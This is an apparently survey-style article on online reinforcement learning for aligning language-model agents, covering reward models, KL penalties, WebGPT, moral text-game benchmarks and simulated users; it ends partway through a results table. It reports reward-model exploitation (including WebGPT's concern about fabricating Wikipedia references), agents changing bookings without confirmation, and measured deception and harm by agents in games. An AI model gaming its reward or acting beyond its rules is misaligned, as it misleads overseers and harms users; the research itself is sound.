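# Online reinforcement learning for aligning language-model agents with human preferences in text environments

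## The training loop, its terms and its origins

Online reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own behaviour. The model acts, a scoring rule gives its behaviour a numerical reward, an update makes high-reward behaviour more likely, and the updated model acts again. If the reward reflects what people want, this procedure can align the model, that is, bring its behaviour closer to human preferences. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human feedback instead of a function that an engineer writes by hand.

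Early work on chatbots mostly treated each reply as a separate problem. A language-model agent takes a series of actions, each a piece of text. Its text environment is whatever responds to those actions in text, such as a game engine, a set of software tools or a person typing. An early action can affect whether later ones succeed, so training has to evaluate whole sequences of actions.

### A booking agent

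When a customer asks an airline's language-model booking agent to change a flight, the agent can write back or call a tool, which means emitting a command that a program runs against the reservation database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates this job for research, with 300 flights between 20 US cities, 2,000 reservations, 13 tools and a second language model that plays the customer.

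The state is everything that affects what happens next. For this setting, *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits it into the contents of the database and the customer's situation, meaning who they are, what they want and how much of it they have revealed. The agent sees only observations, such as the results of a flight search or the customer's latest message, and has to infer the rest of the state. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

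An action is a message the agent sends to the customer or a tool call it makes. It usually consists of many tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in. A turn is one action together with the environment's response, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of turns in one episode. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the customer has a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. In a good trajectory, the agent looks up the reservation, refuses the change and explains why, offers to cancel and rebook instead, and rebooks once the customer agrees. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is encoded in the model's weights and assigns probabilities to actions, so the same request can produce different trajectories on different attempts.

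The policy π picks action a_t in state s_t, and the environment returns a reward r_t and moves to state s_(t+1). A trajectory τ consists of T such turns. *SAPO* (2026) uses this notation for agents that write out reasoning before each command. Only the command reaches the environment, which often returns a single reward at the end of the episode.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast this with ordinary preference tuning, where T equals 1 and the episode ends once the model has answered the prompt. With more turns, the goal is to maximise the expected sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The environment's responses can also vary. The reservation database responds the same way every time, but a customer may answer the same offer with a yes, a no or a new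 demand.

### One pass through the loop

The current policy first attempts each request in a batch, typically several times. Software stores the trajectories and the probabilities that the policy assigned to the tokens it generated.

Developers next collect evidence of what people want. In the simplest case, a person reads two transcripts of the agent handling the same request and marks the better one. People can't judge every trajectory that training needs, so developers usually train a reward model, a separate network that learns from a limited set of these judgements and then gives numerical scores to behaviour no person has read.

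Suppose the reward model gives one attempt at the rebooking 1.2 and another 0.4. The average is 0.8, so the first attempt scored 0.4 above average and the second 0.4 below. The update changes the weights to make the tokens of the first attempt more probable and those of the second less probable. Working out which turn caused the difference in score is called the credit assignment problem. The updated policy then handles new requests, and the cycle repeats.

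The parts of the loop can run at different speeds. Some projects collect human judgements once, train a reward model on them and use it for every update, while others keep collecting new judgements. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model for social chat, with new conversations, annotations and reward models used to develop the later versions.

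### What counts as a preference signal

A preference signal is any evidence of what people want. Kaufmann and colleagues list comparisons and rankings of trajectories, numerical ratings, corrections, advice about actions, comments in ordinary language, and implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that people did not intend as feedback. Nie and colleagues tried several signals from live users, including thumbs up, a "love" reaction, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. These signals vary widely in how directly they reflect preference. For example, a customer who keeps writing to a booking agent may be pleased with it or may still need a ticket.

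A language model that imitates human judgements can also supply the training signal, and much research uses one because it costs less than paying people. Such results show that the agent meets the imitated judgements, but not whether it satisfies people.

A programmed task reward, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone judging what the agent did. In τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the single correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contain the required information. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Human wishes still affect the reward, because Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome would fit them. They also note that an episode can score 1 even if the agent changed an order without asking for confirmation, which breaks its rules and which a real customer might well resent.

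*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a language model can learn online without human judgement in the reward. To test their method, GLAM, the researchers built BabyAI-Text, a text version of the BabyAI grid world of rooms, keys and boxes. At each step the model, a 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, received its goal and a description of what was in view, then chose one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "pick up". The environment gave a reward for reaching the goal. The success rate rose to 0.8 after 250,000 steps and 0.9 after about 600,000, while a version of the network without language pretraining stayed below 0.2 even after 1.5 million.

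Trial and error also worked better than imitation on a simple navigation task. The online agent succeeded 82% of the time, while a copy trained to imitate 400,000 recorded steps from a bot that never failed succeeded 73% of the time.

Carta and colleagues' method, GLAM, updates the model in the same way as RLHF, but they name two differences. The reward comes from the environment instead of a model of human feedback, and the environment determines what the agent sees next, whereas in single-reply RLHF the next state is just the text so far plus one more token. A preference-trained booking agent combines an environment with its own dynamics, as in GLAM, with a reward based on human judgements, as in RLHF. GLAM is good evidence that the training loop works in text environments, but it doesn't show whether people like the result.

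### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two transcripts is better than to give either one a mark out of ten. The Bradley-Terry model connects such choices to numerical scores. If trajectories A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The scores in the booking example, 1.2 and 0.4, differ by 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5. Because the probability depends only on the difference, scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would predict the same choices, and a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own.

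Developers train the reward model on pairs of replies that people have judged. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the person preferred. If the model gave A a probability of 0.69 and the person preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person preferred B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training widens the gap between the two scores when the model ranks the pair correctly but with low confidence, and narrows or reverses the gap when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. Nie and colleagues use this loss in a commercial product, with the character's instructions and the conversation so far as context for each pair.

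The formula assumes that a single scale underlies everyone's choices. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a group can violate this assumption even when each member is consistent. In their example, adapted here to the booking agent, one traveller ranks three itineraries flexible, cheap, fast. Another ranks them cheap, fast, flexible, and a third ranks them fast, flexible, cheap. Two of the three prefer flexible to cheap, two prefer cheap to fast, and two prefer fast to flexible. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the pooled choices will still produce scores, but the disagreement won't be visible in them.

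### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

A policy that simply maximised the reward model's score would sooner or later find behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

J(π) = E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the trajectories that the policy produces. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of π's probability to π_ref's, taken over the policy's own output. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favors text that is unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. In a multi-turn episode, the penalty applies only to the agent's text, because the probabilities of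 the customer's messages and the tool outputs are the same under both models and cancel in the ratio.

The smaller β is, the more the best policy favors the higher-scoring reply. Suppose the reference model chooses between two replies with equal probability, and their scores are again 1.2 and 0.4. Without training, the model's average score is 0.8. A policy that always gives the better reply scores 1.2 but has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, so with β = 1 its objective is 0.51, lower than the untrained model's 0.8. The best policy at that β gives the better reply 69% of the time and has an objective of 0.88. If β falls to 0.1, the best policy gives the better reply 99.97% of the time.

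These optima follow from a formula that Zeng and colleagues derive. The best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A reply that the reference model would never give therefore keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. The formula is exact for single replies but only a guide for conversations, because the agent can reweight only its own replies, not the customer's.

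### Why fresh behaviour matters

Training is online if each update uses behaviour that the current policy has just generated, and offline if the dataset was fixed beforehand. Training on near-policy data, which a slightly older version of the policy produced, falls between the two. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the distinction as a matter of degree. One copy of the model generates replies while another learns, and the generating copy receives the new weights every s updates. Training is online when s = 1 and offline when the generating copy never receives new weights.

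The argument for low s starts from the objective, which averages over the current policy's behaviour. Suppose an airline trains its agent on last year's transcripts, in which the old agent hardly ever offered to cancel and rebook, so the comparisons are between more and less polite refusals. Once the trained policy makes that offer in most conversations, those comparisons contain little information about its new choices, such as whether to mention the cancellation fee before or after the customer agrees. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this mismatch as the main weakness of using another model's pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

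Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of refreshing the training data on single replies to real users' prompts, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model ranked the replies during training, and GPT-4 judged the finished models against a fixed set of reference answers. The win rate was 27.3% before training and 53.2% after offline DPO. It reached 81.6% when the model generating the replies received new weights every ten updates, and 83.1% with fully online DPO. GRPO, another online method, reached 75.2%. Most of the gain over offline DPO thus came from refreshing the data at all, and a lag of ten updates lowered the win rate by only 1.5 percentage points. Allowing such a lag could help with agents whose long episodes make strictly online training slow. However, no person judged the replies, and the tasks had only one turn.

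Sampling from the current policy appears to matter in itself. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports experiments in which neither the coverage nor the quality of offline data convincingly explained the gap between online and offline methods.

There is also some evidence from real users. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on conversation openings from the latest deployed version (near-policy openings) and one on openings from earlier versions. In an A/B test that randomly assigned users to one of the two models, the model trained on near-policy openings scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement and 1.6% higher on breadth. These metrics measure how much people used the product, which is related to preference but not the same.

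Fresh trajectories do not help, however, if the reward model scoring them is out of date. The reward model is trained only on the behaviour that people compared, and every successful update moves the policy further from that behaviour. At Meta, a reward model whose data ended in September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs in the September batch, but on only 55.8% to 57.5% in batches from October, November and December, against 50% for guessing. On pairs from live conversations with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to almost exactly 50%. A team that kept using this model would have been optimising a nearly random reward. Retraining with the December data raised accuracy on the December batches to 74.2% and 66.9%. Policy drift was only part of the cause of the decline, because the product and its traffic also changed over those months.

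### WebGPT and what came after

Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from comparisons to two 2011 papers that independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep learning in 2017. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI taught GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser, an early and unusually well-documented application of the approach to a language-model agent.

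The agent read a written summary of the question and the current page, then issued a command to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage. Its only memory of earlier steps was the summary. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. The environment did not let it fill in forms, because Nakano and colleagues observed that a model able to do so could edit Wikipedia to manufacture a reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this.

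Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the models' answers. They trained a model to imitate the demonstrations, then trained a reward model on roughly 16,000 of the comparisons, using a Bradley-Terry scale on which a one-point difference in score corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer. They used the reward model in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, with the reward given at the end of each episode and a KL penalty at every token for diverging from the imitation model. The second was best-of-n sampling, in which the imitation model answers the question n times and the system returns the highest-scoring answer, without changing the model's weights.

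Human judges preferred the largest reinforcement-learning model to the imitation model 58% of the time, and best-of-64 to the imitation model 68% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little beyond best-of-64 alone, so the final system used no reinforcement learning. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The paper gives more weight to the 56%, since the demonstrators had worked to the same standards and in a similar style.

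Reinforcement learning came second to best-of-64, which makes 64 attempts at every question. Many attempts help because the web is unpredictable and the model can visit many pages before an answer is chosen. Reinforcement learning does its extra computation during training and needs only one attempt per answer, so the team still saw some use for it where computation at answer time is scarce. They also suggested that the reward model may have been least reliable on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced, because most of their comparisons involved answers from imitation and best-of-n sampling. This explanation fits the later evidence on stale reward models. WebGPT generated new behaviour during training but relied on human judgements collected beforehand, so its results do not show how the method would have fared with new comparisons after every few updates.

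Those win rates and GPT-3 are now out of date, and current research favours agents that deal with a user as well as with tools. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains such agents with multi-turn reinforcement learning and tests them on retail, airline and telecom customer service tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer can use tools too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) has real people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a one-way trip from New York to Seattle. Text games also remain in use. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses TextWorld, where an agent types "go south" and reads that it has reached a garden, and *SAPO* uses the household chores in ALFWorld. Most of these environments have a programmed reward for finishing the task, so a developer who wants to train on human preferences has to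 add the judgements separately.

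## Text games that score moral conduct

A text adventure awards points for progress, and researchers can separately label the harm a player does along the way. With both records, they can count how often an agent earns points by lying, stealing or killing. τ-bench has no separate labels for harm, so an agent can break a rule and still be rewarded. Games also let researchers study serious wrongdoing without a real victim and test many agents in the same scene.

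Moral labels are an indirect preference signal because annotators judge types of action in advance, using written criteria. A reward model usually learns from people's judgements of what an agent actually did.

### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 adventures by Infocom, a leading maker of text games in the 1980s, into a test of moral behaviour. Graduate students and computer-science undergraduates learned the games' programming language, then read more than 400,000 lines of source code over six months and labelled the lines where something morally significant happens. When a labelled line runs during play, the environment reports its label.

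Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is rated 3, theft 2, and lying or trespassing 1. A failed attempt is rated one point lower than the completed act, but never below 1. The annotators marked an event if it mattered under at least one of five traditions: jurisprudence, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, ordinary morality and utilitarianism.

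Game points were a poor guide to moral conduct. In expert walkthroughs of the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. The player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard in one scene but none for helping an old man in another.

### Lowering the value of flagged actions

The researchers started from CALM, an existing game-playing agent with two parts. GPT-2, a small language model trained on human walkthroughs, proposes commands, and a separate, smaller network picks one. The smaller network gives each command a Q-value, an estimate of the future points that will follow from it. Reinforcement learning trains only this network.

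To this agent the researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model called RoBERTa that they had trained on moral judgements about short everyday scenarios. It reads each proposed command as a sentence, such as "I take the purse.", and returns a score for how immoral it is. The agent then adjusts its Q-values:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ].

Here c is the situation, a is the command and f(a) is the immorality score. The term 1[f(a) > τ] equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The threshold was 0.39, and the penalty γ was 10, large enough to almost ban commands that scored above the threshold. This method is called policy shaping because it changes how the agent chooses commands without changing the game's reward.

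Suppose the agent is in a market and GPT-2 proposes three commands: "steal purse" with a Q-value of 6.2, "talk to merchant" with 5.1 and "go north" with 4.4. CALM picks each command with a probability proportional to exp(Q), so it would steal the purse 67% of the time. If the classifier gives "steal purse" a score of 0.85, the command's Q-value falls by 10 to −3.8 and its probability falls to about 0.01%. The agent then talks to the merchant 67% of the time and goes north 33% of the time. If the classifier flagged all three commands, each Q-value would fall by 10 and the probabilities would not change, so the method works only when GPT-2 proposes a harmless alternative.

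Hendrycks and colleagues trained agents on all 25 games, starting each game from five different points so that the agents would also meet later scenes. They measured harm by adding up the degrees of all bad actions towards others in an episode. Shaping reduced average harm by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, and lowered it in 22 of the 25 games. Average completion barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. When the researchers replaced the classifier's scores with the games' own labels, harm fell to 0.13 and completion to 3.52%. Most of the remaining harm therefore came from the classifier's errors rather than from a need to do harm to score points.

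They also tried changing the reward, as preference-based training does, by subtracting 0.5 whenever the agent took a flagged action. This was less effective, leaving harm at 2.15 with the classifier and 1.26 with the true labels. The agent has to learn from experience that an action is penalised, and enough points can still outweigh the penalty. An advantage of this method is that the penalty can depend on what the action led to, whereas the policy-shaping classifier judges a command before it has any consequences.

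The agents completed less than 4% of what remained of each game, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a conscience would prevent an agent from finishing. The expert walkthroughs, which take few unnecessary immoral actions, still accumulated an average harm of 14.12, so a full playthrough seems to require some harm. However, most of the harm the trained agents caused did not help them progress. The experts caused 0.14 units of harm per percentage point of completion, compared with 0.85 for the unshaped agent and 0.52 for the shaped one.

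### MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 interactive stories with more than 572,000 scenes. Many of the choices in these stories concern other people. In each scene, the agent picks from a list of actions. The same choice in the same scene always leads to the same next scene, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains, so researchers can read an action's labels from the scene that follows.

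Pan and colleagues had a language model label the half a million scenes because labelling them by hand would have been very expensive. They reported that the model was more accurate than human annotators. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's gold-standard labels as the combined annotations of a group of experts.

The benchmark measures three kinds of misconduct:

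- Power is the agent's ability to influence the world. It is the total, over a playthrough, of four quantities: physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence.
- Ethical violations are the scenes in which the agent breaks a rule of conduct. There are 13 categories, including deception, stealing, spying and killing.
- Disutility is the number of scenes in which the agent's action makes other characters worse off.

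Mujtaba and colleagues compared several agents on ten of the benchmark's test games. The reinforcement-learning agents were small networks, each trained on one game for 50,000 steps to choose from the listed actions. One version was trained with a conscience, the same kind of penalty used in Jiminy Cricket. The language-model agents used the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2, with instructions but no training on the games. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and the three harm measures relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

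| Agent | Type | Points | Power | Disutility | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No learning | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | Small RL network | 29.7 | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Trained with a conscience | Small RL network | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, steered afterwards | Small RL network plus classifiers | 15.6 | 96 | 102 | 100 |
| LLaMA 2 | Prompted language model | 12.8 | 101 | 98 | 104 |
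| LLaMA 2 told to behave ethically | Prompted language model | 12.4 | 99 | 101 | 97 |

Training agents to maximize points more than doubled their score and raised every harm measure by over 60%. Adding an artificial conscience during training removed most of the increase in harm and lowered the score by only 7%, so most of the harm was not necessary for a high score.

The prompted models committed fewer violations than the plain reinforcement-learning agent, but they earned barely more points than random choice. A model that can't pursue the game's goals has little opportunity to cause harm in doing so. Dividing violations by points, similar to what Hendrycks and colleagues did for Jiminy Cricket, gives 3.8 for the agent trained with a conscience, 5.5 for the one trained for points, and about 8 for both LLaMA 2 agents and random choice. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, so these figures are also weak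 evidence about current models.

### Steering after training

The "steered afterwards" agent in the table uses Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, which leaves the trained network unchanged. Classifiers estimate how likely each available action is to involve, say, deception, and the agent then mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_attribute(a).

P_RL comes from the game-playing network and P_attribute from the classifiers. At α = 0 the agent plays only for points, and at α = 1 it follows only the classifiers. The table shows the result for α = 0.5.

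This method lets developers change the agent's priorities without retraining it, but it lowered the game score by 47%, compared with 7% for training with a conscience. It reduced violations by 62 points on the relative scale, compared with 56 for training with a conscience.

False alarms may partly explain that drawback. On average, the classifiers were 89% accurate and detected 90% of the target actions. But only about 100 labelled choices involve killing, while nearly 20,000 do not. A classifier with those average rates would detect about 90 killings and wrongly flag more than 2,000 other choices.

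Reducing one kind of misconduct can increase another. Steering agents away from killing and physical harm tended to come with more deception and spying, probably because in many scenes the alternative to violence is a lie. When the researchers instead steered agents trained with a conscience towards misconduct, deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of agents trained only for points.

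*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) later applied a similar idea to a much stronger prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overseers scored the model's options and kept violations in one MACHIAVELLI game at 8.2%, below the 10% target, although a language model judged what counted as a violation.

### Newer models in the Infocom games

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) again used the Infocom games and their harm labels, this time to test the leading language models of mid-2025. The models were prompted and received no reinforcement learning on the games. Each run lasted up to 500 commands, and the paper measured progress as the share of a game's essential checkpoints reached, so the results are not directly comparable with the 2021 completion scores.

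| Prompted model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |

The hints came from the official booklets that Infocom sold to players. With hints, GPT-5 made 85% more progress and did 27% more harm, while o3 nearly doubled its progress and did slightly less harm. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 got equally far, but Grok 4 did 63% more harm. Harm in these games therefore depends heavily on how a model plays, and much of it seems unnecessary for progress.

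An agent that has run out of useful ideas may start trying things at random, including violent ones, so a harm score partly measures how long an agent spends stuck. Longer runs support this. When Phan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro another 300 commands without hints, its progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the same pattern in much weaker agents, which earned most of their points early in an episode but continued to do harm at a nearly constant rate.

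### Training a language model on moral rewards

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes its own actions. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They trained Gemma2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

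The environment was a repeated prisoner's dilemma described in text. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection 1. If only one player defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player 0. A player who cares only about the current round's points will always defect.

The researchers replaced or supplemented these points with rewards based on two moral theories. The deontological reward, based on duty, penalises the model for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. With the numbers above, defecting against a cooperating opponent raises the model's own points from 3 to 4 but lowers the utilitarian reward from 6 to 4. Defecting also incurs the deontological penalty if the opponent cooperated in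 the previous round.

The two rewards differ when the opponent keeps defecting. The deontological rule allows the model to defect in return. Under the utilitarian reward, the model earns 4 for cooperating, all from the opponent's points, and 2 for defecting, so it does best by letting the opponent exploit it. Reviewing earlier studies, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that moral constraints can encourage cooperation but can also make language models easier for self-interested players to exploit.

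Training on the moral rewards changed the model's strategy, even when it had first learned to play selfishly. Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other two-player games with different payoffs, and some of the moral strategies carried over. This is the most direct evidence here that moral rewards can align a language-model agent through online reinforcement learning. But the model was small and chose between two options, and the new games had the same basic form as the training game. The experiment doesn't show that such a model would refuse to steal in an Infocom adventure, where nobody lists the moral considerations in advance.

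Researchers have also begun to test transfer to less similar situations. *MoralReason* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to teach a model one moral framework on written dilemmas, then testing whether the model applies it to new dilemmas when the prompt no longer mentions the framework.

### Whose morality the labels record

Fixed labels reflect the views of the people who wrote them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that moral norms differ between cultures and change over time, and they strongly discourage using their labels in deployed systems. To check consistency, they had two annotators label 42 scenes independently. The annotators agreed on the broad category every time and on the exact degree 95% of the time. This shows that two people on one project could apply the same guidelines, but not that players or people from other cultures would agree with those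 guidelines.

The labels also leave out some of the context. Hendrycks and colleagues marked an action as bad if it had any bad aspect, even if other considerations might outweigh it. Breaking into a house to rescue a kidnapped child would still count as trespassing. The game would record the rescue separately as a good act, but the main harm score adds up only the bad ones. The classifier used for policy shaping gets even less context, because its input is the command without the surrounding scene. Given "I take the purse.", it can't distinguish stealing a stranger's purse from picking up the player's own.

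Adding up degrees introduces another moral judgement, since three lies then count as much as one killing. The choice of weights can change which agent looks better. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a classifier trained to judge how pleasant a situation is. The agent using it caused more harm overall (2.44 compared with 1.90) but less harm of the most serious degree (0.040 compared with 0.054). Someone who considers a killing a hundred times worse than a theft might prefer that agent.

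Defenders of fixed labels can reply that the labels serve mainly to compare agents and expose gross misconduct. Few people would dispute that an agent should avoid pointless killing, and context is unlikely to explain why Grok 4 did so much more harm than o3 in the same games. The labels are also explicit, so anyone who disagrees with a degree or a weight can change it and recalculate the scores. Tennant and colleagues make a related case for moral rewards, arguing that training on human preference data leaves the values implicit and hard to examine.

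This reply is convincing when the labels are used to compare agents in a game, but less convincing when they are used as a training target or for a public ranking. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that averages six tests, including MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score. A model's position on the index therefore depends partly on the annotators' moral judgments, but this isn't visible in the average.

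One response is to keep different values separate and weight them according to the situation. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) describes training five copies of a 12-billion-parameter language model with PPO, each on a reward for a different moral value. Another model then combined their answers according to a profile of the values that mattered in each case. This allows for disagreement, but each reward still came from a classifier trained on earlier human labels.

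Researchers can also take their standards from published rules. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) draws 847 rules from sources such as the European Union's data-protection law and AI Act, China's personal-information law and common security standards, and turns them into 4,128 workplace-style scenarios for agents. Labels based on these rules have a clearer authority than a small research team's judgement. But the law permits many lies and unkind acts that Jiminy Cricket counts as harm. European and Chinese rules also differ, so a developer still has to decide which rules an agent should follow.

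## Simulated users as the training environment

A text adventure provides its own environment, but training a booking agent requires a user to converse with it, and many conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained each of their agents on roughly 100,000 conversations. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that one of their training runs requires about 4 million user replies.

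Paying people to write all the messages needed for training would be slow and very expensive, and the early conversations would expose them to a half-trained agent. People also never behave exactly the same way twice, which makes it hard to compare two training methods fairly. Many developers therefore have a second language model play the user, as in τ-bench.

### How a simulated user works

A user simulator starts with a goal the agent can't see. Suh and colleagues took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and had a language model summarise what each person was trying to do. The simulator receives this summary, while the agent has to work out the goal from the messages. The language models that judge the conversation also receive the summary, so they can check whether the agent met the goal.

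The simplest simulator is an ordinary language model that is only prompted to role-play a user. The prompt in this experiment includes instructions to stay in character as a human, make vague requests at first, and occasionally make mistakes. Before each message, the model writes a private note on whether the user's request has been met.

A fine-tuned simulator learns from real users' messages instead. Suh and colleagues trained a model on about 269,000 English WildChat conversations to predict what the person wrote next, given the goal and the conversation so far. Each training conversation ended with a special marker, so the model also learned when people stop. One of its faults was that it sometimes repeated its previous message, and the researchers had to make it try again.

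A simulated conversation ends when the simulator produces an end marker or the conversation reaches a length limit. Suh and colleagues allowed five user messages, enough to cover 91% of WildChat conversations, while Qian and colleagues allowed 16 turns.

### The simulator decides what the agent practises

Because a simulated user is part of the environment, its habits help decide which conversations the agent trains on. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the probability of a whole conversation as a product over its turns:

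P(τ) = ∏ P_user(u_(t+1) | c_t) · P_agent(a_(t+1) | c_t, u_(t+1)).

Here c_t is the conversation so far, u is a user message and a is the agent's response. Training changes only the agent's factor, but the average reward depends on both.

Suppose every customer needs to land before noon. If 95% of simulated customers mention this unprompted, an agent that never asks about arrival times fails only 5% of its training conversations, and learning to ask can raise its success rate by at most five percentage points. But if only 40% of real customers mention it, the agent fails 60% of its real conversations.

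Role-played users seem to make the agent's job too easy, at least in customer service. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran the same GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with different customers. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the customer. With two small Qwen models that had not been trained for the role, it succeeded in only 47.6% and 48.7%. The earlier Sim2Real study, with 451 participants, also found systematic differences between real and simulated customers.

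### An experiment that varied only the simulator

These success rates show that simulators differ from people. Suh and colleagues directly tested whether that difference harms training. They started each run from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it with GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Two language models rated how helpful the agent was in each conversation, and the reward was the average of their ratings.

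Only the simulator changed. All four versions used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The plain role-played user invented every message, including the opening one.
- The role-played user with real openings began with a real person's first message and invented the rest.
- The role-played user with personas also began with a real message, then followed a randomly chosen description, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
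- The fine-tuned user began with a real message and continued as its WildChat training had taught it.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous agents. For at least five turns, participants saw both agents' responses side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from the response they picked.

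The agent trained with the plain role-played user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained agent (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so training had no detectable benefit. The agent trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained agent (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the agent trained with the role-played user (53.4% to 61.1%). Participants often called the winning agent's writing more personal and natural, though some who wanted a short answer found it too long.

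The human study is unusually direct evidence because real people judged the trained agents. However, it covered only writing tasks and a small model, and participants never interacted with the agents trained with real openings or personas. The two simulators in the study differed in both their opening messages and their later ones, so the win rates don't separate the benefit of real openings from the benefit of realistic replies.

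### Openings, personas and simulator size

An automated test on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat conversations, helps separate these effects. The agent reads a real conversation and writes the next response, which language models check against about 11 requirements. Suh and colleagues used different models as judges in training. Each win rate in the table is for the row's agent against the column's agent, with a margin of error under three points.

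| Agent trained with | vs untrained | vs plain role-play | vs real openings | vs personas | vs fine-tuned | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-played user | 55.4% | – | 44.8% | 43.4% | 36.1% | 53.6% |
| Role-play, real openings | 59.9% | 55.2% | – | 49.0% | 40.0% | 56.6% |
| Role-play, personas | 61.3% | 56.6% | 51.0% | – | 41.5% | 57.7% |
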